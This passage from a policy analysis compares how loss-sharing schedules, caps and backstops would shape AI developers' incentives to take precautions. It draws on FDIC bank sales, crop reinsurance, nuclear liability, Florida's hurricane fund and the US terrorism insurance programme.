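A falling share also works better when a developer is overconfident. Suppose again that the developer thinks a $200 billion incident is a tenth as likely as it is. Each schedule costs it $24 million a year on average, but the developer would estimate the cost at about $8.5 million under the falling share and $4.4 million under the rising one. The estimate is lower under the rising share because more of the cost comes from the largest losses, which developers are worst at imagining.

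On the other hand, a rising share adds the most incentive where other incentives are weakest. The government will learn to price precautions against mid-sized incidents sooner than precautions against catastrophes, so it might eventually reward precaution D through the premium but never C. I don't expect it to learn quickly, since in the example a given developer has even a $20 billion incident only three times in a thousand years.

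The falling share gives the developer the least to gain from persuading a court that somebody else caused part of a loss. If the court attributed $50 billion of a $200 billion loss to another party, the developer would save $3.5 billion under the falling share, $5 billion under the fixed one and $6.5 billion under the rising one. But the falling share creates a bigger argument over what counts as a single incident. Suppose attackers exploit the same flaw in a model twice, a month apart, and do $50 billion of damage each time. If a court treats the attacks as one incident, the developer pays the deductible once and sooner reaches the second band, where its share is lower.

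| | One $100 billion incident | Two $50 billion incidents | Saved by counting them as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $14.5 billion | $19 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Rising | $13.75 billion | $14.5 billion | $0.75 billion |
| Falling | $15.25 billion | $23.5 billion | $8.25 billion |

How the bands are drafted matters more than either of these. In all three schedules, each percentage applies only to the dollars inside its band, so the developer's share doesn't jump when losses pass $50 billion. If the second percentage instead applied to everything above the deductible, a developer on the falling schedule would owe $6.75 billion above its deductible after a $50 billion loss but $3.2 billion after a $51 billion loss. It would save about $3.5 billion by letting the disaster grow. On the rising schedule, the same extra billion in losses would cost the developer about $3.7 billion, and the two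 sides would dispute every claim near the line. Chi and colleagues note that customers have a reason to misreport their losses when the insurer's payment grows faster than the loss.

A fixed share needs only one percentage, while a schedule with two bands needs two percentages and a threshold between them. Nobody has the data to say whether that threshold should be $50 billion or $150 billion. The three schedules cost the developer the same only if the probabilities in the example are right. If $200 billion incidents were half as common, and $2 billion incidents correspondingly more common, the falling share would cost the developer about 17% more than the rising one.

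### The falling share for failed banks

The US government has used a falling share on a large scale. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, takes over failed banks and tries to sell them to healthy ones. Buyers are wary of a failed bank's loans, so since 1991 the FDIC has often agreed to pay most of the losses on them. The buyer manages the loans and tries to collect from the borrowers, and its share of the losses gives it a reason to do this well.

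The first such sale was of Southeast Bank in Miami, which had nearly $10.5 billion in assets. The buyer bore 15% of the losses on most of the loans. According to the FDIC's *Managing the Crisis*, officials wanted a share high enough for the buyer to treat the loans as if its own money were at risk, and low enough to reduce the effect of a bad initial estimate of the losses. For credit cards, the buyer's share rose from 15% in the first year to 35% in the fifth. This fits the argument from evidence, since a loss in the fifth year depends more on the buyer's management than a loss in the first does.

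In 1992 the FDIC settled on a standard agreement in which the buyer's share of losses fell as losses grew. The buyer paid 20% of losses up to the FDIC's estimate of what the loans would lose, and 5% of any losses beyond that. Buyers had little time to inspect the loans and property values were dropping, so they feared catastrophic losses. The lower share, which officials called a "stop-loss" mechanism, was a way to limit that fear.

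Past the threshold, a buyer would spend no more than five cents to avoid a dollar of loss, down from 20 cents below it. The threshold was set at the expected loss, so if the FDIC's estimates were roughly right, many buyers could expect to pass it. In the worked example, by contrast, the falling share changes at $50 billion, well above the average incident of $27.2 billion.

The FDIC brought the same terms back in 2008, when banks began failing again. It stopped offering the 95% cover for agreements signed after March 26, 2010, and buyers then generally paid 20% of losses throughout (FDIC 2010). By that time, 97 sales had included the 95% cover, 32% of all loss-sharing sales between 2008 and 2013.

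Price seems to have been the reason for the change. *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the crisis, attributes the decision to improving markets. Jones Day's *FDIC Changes Loss-Sharing on Failed Bank P&As* (2010), a law firm's note to clients, adds that the FDIC hoped to reduce the cost of dealing with failed banks, which had averaged 27.7% of their assets in 2009. Buyers had become willing to take more risk. In April 2010 TD Bank bought three failed Florida banks with the FDIC covering only half the losses. American Banker's *FDIC Moving Away from 80% Loan Guarantees* reports that TD Bank had proposed the even split to win the auction. In June the FDIC began asking buyers to bid on the percentage.

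In September 2010 the FDIC introduced a three-band agreement designed to give buyers more reason to keep losses down. The FDIC covered a high proportion of the first losses, which were likely however well the buyer managed the loans, and a low proportion of losses in the middle band. It again covered a high proportion of losses above a second threshold, which were unlikely unless the buyer had managed the loans badly or markets had deteriorated. The buyer's share was therefore highest where its own work probably made the most difference, much as Holmström's theory recommends. But the agreement was so complex that the FDIC used it only 27 times.

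None of this shows how much the 5% share cost in poorly managed loans. The FDIC's *Loss-Share Questions and Answers* estimates that loss sharing had saved $40.6 billion by June 2012 compared with selling the loans for cash, but it does not estimate the savings compared with a flat 20% share. The sales with the 5% share also came in the worst part of the crisis, so they might well have lost more under any terms. Besides making buyers share losses, the FDIC inspected their records every year, required quarterly reports and could stop paying a buyer that broke the rules.

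Two differences limit the lesson for AI. The buyer of a failed bank did not make the bad loans, whereas a developer builds the system that causes the disaster. The FDIC also had to attract buyers and could test its terms in an auction, whereas a government that makes its backstop compulsory doesn't need to attract developers and can't hold an auction for a developer's own losses. The fear of an unknowable catastrophe still applies to AI, and so does the problem with three bands. If bankers and their regulators found three bands too complicated for ordinary loans, the same arrangement seems unlikely to work for an AI disaster.

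### Crop insurers' share of bad years

American crop insurance uses a falling share. Private companies sell the policies to farmers, and the government reinsures the companies. The Risk Management Agency's *2027 SRA* (2026), the standard agreement between the government and the insurers, sets the terms for the year that began in July 2026. An insurer first decides how much of its business in each state to keep, with a minimum of 35% for ordinary policies. If claims on that part exceed the premiums, the insurer pays a share of the excess, and this share falls as losses grow.

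| Claims as a percentage of premiums | Insurer's share in five Midwestern states | Insurer's share in other states |
|---|---|---|
| 100% to 160% | 65% | 42.5% |
| 160% to 220% | 45% | 20% |
| 220% to 500% | 10% | 5% |
| Above 500% | 0% | 0% |

An insurer that has kept $100 million of premiums in Iowa, one of the five states, bears $66 million of the $120 million excess over premiums if claims come to $220 million. If claims come to $500 million, it bears $94 million of the $400 million excess, so the last $280 million of claims costs it only $28 million. In most other states it would bear $51.5 million of the same $400 million excess. At the end of the year the government also takes on 6.5% of the insurer's combined gain or loss, which reduces these figures slightly.

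The insurer's share of profits also falls as profits grow. In the five states it keeps 75% of the first slice of any gain, 40% of the next and 5% of the rest. Its share is therefore largest when claims are close to premiums, and smaller in very good or very bad years.

The argument from evidence can explain this shape. A crop insurer must accept every eligible farmer, so it has little control over its risks. Checking claims carefully might make the difference between claims of 95% and 110% of premiums, but claims of 300% are probably due to a drought. A very bad year is therefore weak evidence of how careful the insurer was, and charging the insurer heavily for it would add risk without much improving its work. Solvency explains the shape equally well, because a drought hits thousands of farms at once and could ruin an insurer that had to pay 65% of the whole loss.

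How far this supports a falling share for AI depends on what makes an AI disaster large. If the difference between a $20 billion loss and a $200 billion loss is mostly luck, such as which hospitals used the model that week, the developer is in much the same position as the crop insurer. The comparison doesn't hold if the difference is whether anyone had rehearsed a shutdown, because the developer can influence that.

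Crop insurers can also choose between schedules, which creates a risk for the government. They may place policies worth up to 75% of their premiums in a state into a separate Assigned Risk Fund, where they keep only 20% of the business and pay 7.5%, 6% and 3% of the excess in the three bands. An insurer that knows which farms are the worst risks can pass most of those losses to the government. The Risk Management Agency generally makes insurers decide within about a month of the deadline for selling the policies, so they can't wait to see how the harvest turns out.

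AI developers would have the same advantage if a government let them choose their schedule. A developer that privately believed its incidents would be rare but enormous would choose the falling share. After a $200 billion incident, it would pay $4.5 billion less than under the rising share.

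## Caps on the share and the limit of the developer's wealth

American crop insurers pay nothing toward claims above 500% of their premiums. A government could similarly cap what an AI developer pays above its deductible at a fixed sum, K. The developer would then know the most it could owe for one incident. But once its payments reached the cap, it would owe nothing for further losses, just like a developer that had only a deductible and had used it up.

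### What a cap removes

Suppose the developer in the example has its usual $5 billion deductible and 10% share, but the government caps the share at $5 billion. The developer hits that cap when losses reach $55 billion, because 10% of the $50 billion above the deductible is $5 billion. The developer then pays $10 billion in total, whether the loss is $55 billion or $200 billion.

Precaution B, which cuts a $200 billion loss to $20 billion, now saves the developer only $3.5 billion per incident, so its value to the developer falls from $18 million to $3.5 million a year. The value of Precaution C, which cuts the same loss to $100 billion, falls from $10 million a year to nothing. Moving every customer onto a single system, which makes incidents rarer but far larger, would raise the developer's expected payments by about $5 million a year instead of $43 million.

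Raising the percentage without raising the cap would make this worse. With a 50% share and the same $5 billion cap, the developer's share would reach the cap at a loss of $15 billion. The developer would pay $10 billion after either a $20 billion or a $200 billion incident, so precaution B would be worth nothing to it.

A lower share with no cap can also cost the developer about $5 billion after the largest incident, if it is set at 2.56% of the $195 billion above the deductible. But the developer keeps paying this share however large the losses get. The table compares the uncapped share with the capped one and with a compromise in which the developer pays 10% until losses reach $55 billion and 2% after that.

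| Share above the deductible | Developer pays after a $200 billion loss | Precaution A, a year | Precaution B, a year | Precaution C, a year | Precaution D, a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, no cap | $24.5 billion | $28 million | $18 million | $10 million | $3 million |
| 10%, capped at $5 billion | $10 billion | $21 million | $3.5 million | $0 | $3 million |
| 2.56%, no cap | $10 billion | $19 million | $4.6 million | $2.6 million | $0.8 million |
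| 10% to $55 billion, then 2% | $12.9 billion | $22 million | $6.4 million | $2 million | $3 million |

The low uncapped share does better than the capped one on the largest losses and worse on mid-sized ones, such as the $20 billion incidents that precaution D makes smaller. The compromise, a falling share with a very low second band, keeps the full reward for D and some reward for C, but the developer pays another $2.9 billion after the worst incident. A government tempted by a cap should probably consider this compromise first.

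### Wealth as a cap nobody chose

Every developer's losses are already capped, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Under full liability, without insurance or a backstop, a developer worth $60 billion would gain nothing from precaution C, since a $100 billion incident and a $200 billion one would both ruin it.

With the backstop, it could pay what it owed after either incident, so C would be worth $10 million a year. A developer worth W goes on paying part of each additional dollar until losses reach

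D + (W − D)/c.

This developer's money would run out at a loss of $555 billion. With a smaller share of 5%, it would last until the loss reached $1,105 billion.

Full liability does better on the other three precautions, though.

| | Full liability, developer worth $60 billion | $5 billion deductible and 10% share | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution A, a year | $66 million | $28 million | $136 million |
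| Precaution B, a year | $40 million | $18 million | $180 million |
| Precaution C, a year | $0 | $10 million | $100 million |
| Precaution D, a year | $30 million | $3 million | $30 million |

The share gives the developer a stronger incentive than full liability only when the developer would be ruined, or nearly ruined, even with the precaution in place. For a precaution that would reduce the $200 billion loss, this means the remaining loss would have to be above about $44 billion. A backstop can therefore improve on bankruptcy, but only for a narrow group of precautions against enormous losses.

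Limited wealth can also encourage a company to spend on safety. The company can't later lose that money in court, so if an accident would bankrupt it, part of its safety spending comes out of what its victims could have collected. This makes safety cheaper for the company. But Trout, reviewing the research, reports that the effect applies only to care that makes accidents less likely, and that it matters little when accidents are rare. It would do nothing for B or C. For similar reasons, some of the theory favours requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets if they mainly control how often accidents happen, and to buy liability insurance if they mainly control how large accidents are.

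Owners also want to avoid bankruptcy because they would lose the company's future profits. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company whose main threat is a lawsuit may take more care than society would want. A company in the model whose main threat is poor profits takes less care than its limited wealth alone would predict, because spending on safety brings bankruptcy closer. Trout thinks AI startups worry more about falling behind their competitors than about a rare disaster. Wanting to avoid bankruptcy can strengthen the case for A and B but not for C, which wouldn't save the company.

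Whether this applies to the leading developers, and how much, depends on their wealth. Trout put Anthropic at about $60 billion and OpenAI at $300 billion in 2025. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay a $20 billion judgment, but that many startups could not. Those values are now far out of date. Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of public trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If a company could really raise that much, it would pay a $200 billion loss in full, and full liability would give it the right incentive for all four precautions. A backstop with a 10% share would weaken its incentive for each of them.

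But much of a developer's market value depends on expected future profits, and a disaster could remove them by driving away customers or leading regulators to withdraw its products. Anthropic's share price swung widely even without a disaster. It fell below the offer price within a week (Terrats, 2026, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*), and by December 4 it was about 45% above it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). If a disaster wiped out 90% of a $1.75 trillion valuation, the company would be worth $175 billion and could no longer pay a $200 billion loss, though it could pay a 10% share seven times over. Even the $175 billion might be hard to turn into cash. Trout points out that much of what AI startups own is intangible, such as algorithms and a brand, and that their staff can leave.

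### The case for a cap

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes making AI developers liable for catastrophes without proof of fault, but only up to a limit. He argues that insurers need the limit to offer cover, and that premiums would be prohibitive without it. He responds to the worry about moral hazard by pointing out that bankruptcy already limits liability. If the law sets the cap well above what a developer could pay and requires the developer to buy insurance up to that level, more money is at stake than when bankruptcy is the only limit.

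Trout mentions $200 billion as a level above which raising the cap would probably produce little extra care, because he expects spending on safety against such rare events to respond weakly to the size of the penalty. He expects developers to do less AI work instead. That is his judgment rather than a measured result, and doing less of something dangerous can itself be a useful precaution. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't support the very different cap in the example, which stops the developer's payments at a loss of $55 billion. Insurability doesn't require such a cap either, since an insurer can limit its own policy without the government limiting what the developer owes.

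Investors and lenders also like to know the worst that can happen. In 1957 Congress capped the liability of nuclear plant owners through the Price-Anderson Act, partly to encourage private investment, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2024) describes the limits as crucial to establishing the industry, which still considers them a condition for building new reactors. The leading AI developers seem to need this help much less. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic's offering came to about $81 billion of shares, and investors bought them even though the company's liability was not capped and it had warned that its insurance might not cover a catastrophe. They may have expected a rescue or thought a catastrophe very unlikely.

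A better argument for a cap is that it may keep the developer in business. After an incident, the developer's engineers may be the only people who can repair the model, and a bankrupt company may lose them. If a developer could afford $10 billion but not $24.5 billion, the cap would prevent its bankruptcy. However, a government can protect the developer in other ways that preserve the developer's incentive to limit the damage.

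### Paying over time or in shares

One way is to cap the developer's annual payments instead of its total payment. Suppose the developer pays its deductible at once but no more than $1 billion a year toward its share. It would then pay a share of $19.5 billion over about 20 years after a $200 billion incident, or $9.5 billion over about ten years after a $100 billion incident.

The developer would care less about the extra $10 billion because it would be due so late. With interest at 5% a year, it is worth about $4.9 billion in today's money, so precaution C would be worth about $4.9 million a year to the developer. That is about half its value with immediate payment, but more than under the $5 billion cap, which made it worth nothing. Victims would not have to wait 20 years, because the government could pay them at once and collect from the developer later. The government would then be a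 long-term creditor of a company it regulates, which would give it a financial reason to keep that company profitable.

The developer could also pay in new shares, as Citigroup did for its guarantee. If the company were worth $60 billion after a $200 billion incident, it could settle the $24.5 billion it owed by giving the government about 41% of the company. If it were worth the same after a $100 billion incident, it could settle the $14.5 billion it owed with about 24%. The company would keep the cash it needed to operate. Existing shareholders would lose as much as if it had paid in cash, so C would still be worth $10 million a year.

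Neither method preserves the incentive if the developer owes more than it is worth. Payment in shares would also require someone to value the company just after a disaster, when any estimate would be little more than a guess.

### Bailouts that developers expect

A developer that expects the government to forgive part of its debt will behave as if its share were smaller. If the developer in the example thinks there is an even chance that the government will waive everything it owes above $10 billion, precaution C is worth $5 million a year to it instead of $10 million. A $5 billion cap on the share has the same effect as a waiver the developer is sure to get.

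Trout thinks companies can count on such help only if the disaster is large enough to force an emergency response and the government considers the industry essential. He believes that AI catastrophes could meet the first condition and that the AI industry increasingly meets the second. The help could be a bailout, but the government might also contain the damage itself, pay relief to victims, or give the company a loan or a generous contract. But public anger after a disaster could lead to harsh regulation instead. Trout's brief look at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggested that the companies responsible received little charity, though they relied on the government's emergency services.

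The chance of a waiver probably depends on the size of the bill. A government may find it easy to collect $10 billion from a healthy company, but nearly impossible to collect $24.5 billion if that would close a company that the armed forces and thousands of hospitals depend on. An uncapped share that nobody expects the government to enforce could therefore give developers less incentive than a smaller share that it would enforce. This is a good reason to prefer payment in instalments or company stock to a single cash payment, because the government could no longer justify a waiver as necessary for the company's survival. The government could also require developers to set some of the money aside in advance.

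### Losses that nobody could pay or collect

Some disasters would exhaust any developer's wealth, even if its share of the loss were small. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States more than $10 trillion. A 10% share of a $10 trillion loss would be about $1 trillion, which a developer could hardly raise after causing the disaster. If a disaster killed everyone, there would be no court to order the payment or government to receive it.

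Making a developer pay a percentage of the loss cannot deter it from taking risks like these, so a government would have to charge for the risks before any loss occurs. Trout suggests that the premium in his own scheme would work as a tax on the risk rather than as insurance. He also expects some of the work developers do to avoid insurable catastrophes to make uninsurable ones less likely, to the extent that the two have the same causes.

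Courts could also charge developers after a near miss. Trout and colleagues describe legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal to expand punitive damages so that a developer whose accident could easily have been far worse also pays for the risk it took. If a $2 billion incident had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a $10 trillion loss, the extra damages would be $10 billion. If the chance had been one in 100, they would be $100 billion, which a developer worth $60 billion couldn't pay. A backstop would have to exclude these damages, or the government would pay most of the penalty. Courts would also have to estimate how close the accident came to catastrophe. Other scholars would rather limit punitive damages to make the risk easier to insure.

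### The nuclear operators' equal shares

The American nuclear scheme includes a cap, payment over time and shared liability. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance for damage to the public. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme split the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The NRC counted 95 reactors in July 2025, so this second layer could supply about $15 billion. The owners may then owe another 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor. After that, Congress has to decide whether to provide more.

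The owner of the reactor that had the accident pays no more than anyone else. If it owns one reactor, its share of each additional dollar of damage is as follows.

| Damage to the public | Who pays | Marginal share of an at-fault owner with one reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $500 million | The site's private insurance | 0% |
| $500 million to about $16.3 billion | All reactor owners equally | About 1.05% |
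| Above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | 0% |

An owner with ten reactors would pay about 10.5% in the middle layer because of its size, regardless of fault. After a single-reactor accident that did $90 billion of damage, an at-fault owner with one reactor would have paid about $166 million, or 0.2% of the loss. By comparison, the Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public.

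Reactor owners have other reasons to be careful. An accident can destroy a plant worth billions, and the NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site to pay for stabilising the reactor and cleaning up the site. But these costs don't grow with the damage to the surrounding towns, so they mostly encourage owners to prevent accidents.

Between them, the owners pay all of each extra dollar in the middle layer, which should lead them to watch one another. But Congress added this shared layer in 1975, and Trout notes that the owners did not form a mutual insurer or an effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By then they had seen a disaster, and they also began to pay premiums in advance, so a capped charge that might fall due one day seems to have done little by itself. CSIS and the blueprint should rely only cautiously on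 a similar layer to keep AI developers careful.

No accident has required payments from the second layer. Three Mile Island, the most expensive so far, led to payments of about $71 million. If the layer were needed, no owner would have to pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, so the full charge would take more than six years to collect. The Congressional Research Service notes that this annual limit protects the owners but could delay payments to the public.

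### Florida's hurricane insurers

Florida caps the government's payments instead of the insurers'. Hurricane Andrew caused more than $15 billion of insured losses in 1992 and bankrupted at least 11 insurers. The state then set up a fund that reimburses home insurers for part of their hurricane losses, and nearly all of them must join. According to the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund's *2025 Annual Report*, each insurer pays its losses in full up to a retention. Above that, the fund pays 90%, 75% or 45% of losses, depending on which share the insurer chose in advance. Once the fund reaches its maximum payout to an insurer, that insurer bears all further losses.

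An insurer that paid a $1 million premium for 90% cover in the 2025–26 season had a retention of about $7.8 million and a maximum payout of about $13.2 million. The payout includes an allowance for the cost of handling claims, so the cover ran out at losses of about $21 million. The insurer's marginal share was 100% up to $7.8 million, 10% from there to $21 million, and 100% above that. With losses of $40 million, it would have borne about $28 million.

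The amounts for the whole industry are much larger. In the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund's *Claims-Paying Capacity Estimates* (2026), insurers' combined retention for 2026–27 is $11.93 billion, the fund's limit is $17 billion, and the insurers' share of the losses between the two is at most $3.48 billion. In a once-in-a-century hurricane season, losses would be about $73 billion, and the fund would pay less than a quarter of them.

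Insurers can't prevent hurricanes, but they can choose which homes to cover and check claims carefully. This design gives them the most reason to do so in the worst years, but it works only while they have money. Suppose a government stopped covering AI losses at $200 billion, and a developer worth $60 billion had to pay everything above that. The developer would already have paid $24.5 billion, so it would go bankrupt when losses reached $235.5 billion. If it had instead kept paying a 10% share, it would not have gone bankrupt until losses reached $555 billion. The US terrorism programme also has a limit, at $100 billion.

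Florida's insurers seem to choose their share based on price. Their average cover fell from 84.74% in 2025 to 81.63% in 2026, as private reinsurance became cheaper and easier to find, so reinsurers have probably taken on some of the extra share. The Florida House of Representatives' *HB 1349* (2026), a bill to amend the fund's rules, proposed a 100% option. An insurer that chose it would have no share of the losses between its retention and the limit.

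If the fund runs out of cash, it can borrow and repay the debt through a surcharge on most property and casualty insurance in the state. The surcharge for one year's storms can be up to 6% of premiums. Paying over time makes large losses affordable, as it does for reactor owners. But customers pay the surcharge whether their insurer is careful or careless, so it doesn't reward care.

### What patients do after reaching a spending limit

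Many American health plans cap what a patient pays in a year, so researchers can observe how people behave after they reach the cap. *Intertemporal Substitution in Health Care Demand* (Lin and Sacks, 2016) uses data from the RAND experiment, which randomly assigned people either to free care or to plans in which they paid a percentage of each bill up to a yearly limit, after which care was free for the rest of the year.

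People who reach a limit tend to be sicker, so comparing these patients directly with the free-care group would be misleading. Lin and Sacks therefore compared everyone in the two groups during the last month of the year. The patients with a limit had spent much less over the whole year, but in that month they spent slightly more than people whose care was always free, even though most of them had not reached the limit. Those who had reached it must have been spending far more than they would have if their care had always been free.

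Patients appear to have been stocking up on care before they had to pay again. The effect was strongest for dental work and other care that can wait, and weakest for urgent care. Lin and Sacks estimate that a temporary cut of 10 percentage points in the patient's share of the cost raised spending by $17 a month, compared with about $7 for a permanent cut.

Wain, Ritzwoller and Perraillon (2025), in *Quantifying Changes to Healthcare Utilization After a Reduction in Cost-sharing*, studied families insured by Kaiser Permanente in Colorado between 2016 and 2019. They used accidents as a natural experiment, because the bills from one member's serious injury can use up the family's deductible and make care cheaper for everyone else. Reaching the deductible raised the chance that an uninjured relative visited an emergency department by 10 percentage points, and almost a quarter of the additional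 visits were potentially avoidable. The results were similar for families that reached their overall spending limit. However, an injury can also change a family's behaviour in other ways. Wain and colleagues mention that looking after a relative takes time and brings people into more contact with doctors.

These studies support the prediction that people economise less once a cap has removed the cost to them, but we can infer little from the size of the effect about AI developers. Unlike a patient who gets another appointment, a developer gains nothing from another billion dollars of damage except the money and effort it saved by not preventing it. Patients also misunderstand their plans. In the Colorado study, check-ups fell by 5.7 percentage points after families reached the deductible, although the check-ups had been free all along. A large company's lawyers would know exactly when its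 cap applied, so it might respond more consistently than patients do. It could even do something like stocking up, by trying to have unrelated losses counted as part of an incident that had already reached the cap.

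## How the US terrorism insurance programme splits losses

The US government already runs a backstop that combines a deductible with a fixed percentage above it. Congress created it in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA), after insurers withdrew terrorism cover in response to the September 11 attacks. The Treasury acts as a reinsurer for companies that sell property and liability insurance to businesses. Each insurer pays its deductible and then 20% of its further losses, which is twice the developer's share in the AI example.

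In structure, the US terrorism insurance programme is the closest existing model for a share above the deductible. But Congress designed it to keep insurance available, and several of its features prevent the 20% share from doing much to encourage care.

### From an attack to a payment

The House Financial Services Committee's report *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), on a bill to renew the programme, reprints the main parts of the current law. The Treasury can't pay anything until its Secretary has consulted the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security and certified that an act of terrorism took place. The act must be violent or dangerous, and part of an effort to coerce the public or the government. The damage must be in the United States, with a few exceptions such as attacks on American airliners. The Secretary can't certify an act that caused $5 million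 or less in insured losses, and nobody can challenge the Secretary's decision on certification in court.

Insured losses from certified attacks must also exceed the programme trigger of $200 million across the whole industry in a calendar year. Each insurer then bears a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned the year before from all eligible kinds of business insurance, not just terrorism cover. Above the deductible, the Treasury pays 80% of losses and the insurer pays 20%.

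Suppose an insurer earned $1 billion in premiums last year and now has $1.2 billion in losses from a certified attack. Its deductible is $200 million. It also pays 20% of the remaining $1 billion, which is another $200 million. The insurer therefore pays $400 million and the Treasury pays $800 million.

Once the industry's insured losses for the year reach $100 billion, the Treasury and insurers that have met their deductibles stop paying, and the insured businesses bear the rest. If losses came to $150 billion, those businesses would collect, on average, about two thirds of their insured losses.

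| Stage of the losses | Who pays the next dollar | Insurer's marginal share |
|---|---|---|
| Within the insurer's deductible | Insurer | 100% |
| Above the deductible, industry losses up to $100 billion | Treasury and insurer | 20% |
| Above the deductible, industry losses over $100 billion | Policyholders | 0% |

The limit would weaken the incentive that a share gives AI developers, as any cap does. If the developer in the AI example paid 20% of losses between its deductible and $100 billion, and nothing above that, precaution B would be worth $16 million a year to it. With a 10% share and no limit, B would be worth $18 million a year.

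The trigger causes a different problem, because it makes an insurer's payment fall suddenly as losses grow. Suppose a small insurer with $100 million in premiums covers every building damaged in an attack. If losses are exactly $200 million, it gets nothing from the Treasury and pays the full $200 million. If losses are $201 million, it pays its $20 million deductible plus 20% of the rest, or about $56 million, which is almost $144 million less.

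An insurer with losses just below the trigger can't make the attack worse, but it would have a strong reason to settle a few claims generously to push the total above the trigger. An AI developer in the same position might be able to let the damage grow. If the government added a $10 billion trigger to the example's $5 billion deductible and 10% share, the developer would owe $10 billion for losses at the trigger and about $5.5 billion for losses just above it. A government copying the programme should leave out the trigger, since a large deductible already keeps the government from paying for small incidents.

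### How the Treasury gets its money back

The Treasury charges insurers nothing in advance, but the law requires it to recover some of its spending afterwards through a surcharge on business insurance policies. The amount depends on how much of the loss Congress thinks the industry should bear over time, which is now set at the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over the previous three years. *APCIA backs House action on seven-year TRIA reauthorization* (Recamara, 2026) reports eligible premiums of $314.1 billion in 2024, which implies combined deductibles of about $63 billion for 2025.

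The shortfall is that figure or the total insured loss, whichever is smaller, minus the losses insurers have borne. The Treasury must collect 140% of the shortfall. If the $1.2 billion loss above were the only one that year, the shortfall would be the $800 million the Treasury paid, and the surcharge would raise $1.12 billion, which is $320 million more than the Treasury paid out. For an attack in 2026, current law requires the Treasury to finish collecting by September 2029.

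After a much larger attack, the Treasury might recover only part of its money. Suppose the industry's figure is $60 billion and losses reach $100 billion, of which insurers pay $40 billion and the Treasury pays $60 billion. Insurers have paid $20 billion less than the industry's figure, so the compulsory surcharge raises $28 billion. The Treasury may choose to recover more through a further surcharge of up to 3% of premiums a year, or leave taxpayers to bear the remaining $32 billion.

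The Congressional Record (2026) prints the Congressional Budget Office's estimate that renewing the programme would raise both spending and revenue by several billion dollars and reduce the deficit by more than $1 billion. The government collects 140% of most of its likely payments, which helps to explain why it can expect to take in more than it spends.

### How insurers' part of the losses grew

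Congress first set much easier terms for insurers. In 2003 the deductible was 7% of premiums, and the Treasury paid 90% of losses above it. The next table shows how the terms changed and what the insurer with $1 billion in premiums would have paid toward its $1.2 billion loss in each period.

| Period | Deductible, as a share of premiums | Insurer's share above it | Programme trigger | Insurer pays |
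|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 7% | 10% | None | $183 million |
| 2004 | 10% | 10% | None | $210 million |
| 2005 | 15% | 10% | None | $255 million |
| 2006 | 17.5% | 10% | $50 million, from April | $277.5 million |
| 2007 to 2015 | 20% | 15% | $100 million | $350 million |
| 2020 onwards | 20% | 20% | $200 million | $400 million |

Between 2016 and 2020 the insurer's share rose by one percentage point a year and the trigger by $20 million a year.

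Congress made these increases to move costs from taxpayers to insurers as the insurers recovered. The 2002 act described the programme as temporary, and its stated purposes included giving private markets time to stabilise, start pricing terrorism again and build up capital. The two increases affect incentives differently. Raising the insurers' share of losses above the deductible from 10% to 20% doubled their incentive to limit a loss that was certain to exceed the deductible, because they would pay twice as much of each additional dollar. Raising the deductible itself from 7% to 20% gave them no further reason to limit such a loss.

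A government could phase in an AI developer's share in the same way, which would give developers and their investors time to prepare. But the incentive would be weakest in the first few years.

### The 2026 renewal

The programme is due to expire at the end of 2027. On June 29, 2026, the House of Representatives voted 373–15 to extend it to the end of 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 by unanimous consent on September 28. The next day, Hemenway (2026) reported in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* that lawmakers still had to reconcile the two bills, and that insurers hoped a final version would reach the president by the end of the year. No extension appears to have become law by early December.

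The House bill would raise the certification threshold from $5 million to $10 million for attacks in 2029 or later. It would not change the deductible, the 80/20 split, the $200 million trigger or the $100 billion limit. Some summaries confuse the certification threshold with the trigger. The Real Estate Roundtable's *Senators Introduce Bipartisan Seven-Year TRIA Extension*, for example, describes the House bill as raising the "program trigger" from $5 million to $10 million.

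That trade group expected only minimal differences between the House and Senate versions. After the Senate vote, Rosanes (2026) wrote in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* that the two chambers differed on key thresholds.

The other main change in the House bill is a timetable for certification. The Treasury would have to announce a review within 30 days of starting it and decide within 90 days of the announcement. If it lacked information, it could extend the review to as much as a year after the damage. Timing would matter even more for AI, because investigators might need months to establish which company's model caused a loss, and until then neither victims nor the developer would know whether the backstop applied.

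Representative John Rose, a Republican from Tennessee, proposed an amendment to make insurers bear more of the losses. It would have lowered the Treasury's share in steps to 70%, raised the trigger to $250 million and ordered a study of an annual fee. With a 30% share, the insurer in the example would have paid $500 million of its $1.2 billion loss. The committee rejected the amendment 49 to 2. The dissent printed in its report argues that taxpayers give insurers "free reinsurance" and that well-capitalised companies no longer need so much help. The dissent focuses on who should pay and barely addresses whether a larger insurer share would reduce losses.

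### The share falls on the insurer

A building's owner can install barriers, rehearse an evacuation or keep copies of its data elsewhere. The insurer bears the 20% share but can do none of this. The owner benefits from limiting an insured loss only if the insurer charges less for cover or requires precautions.

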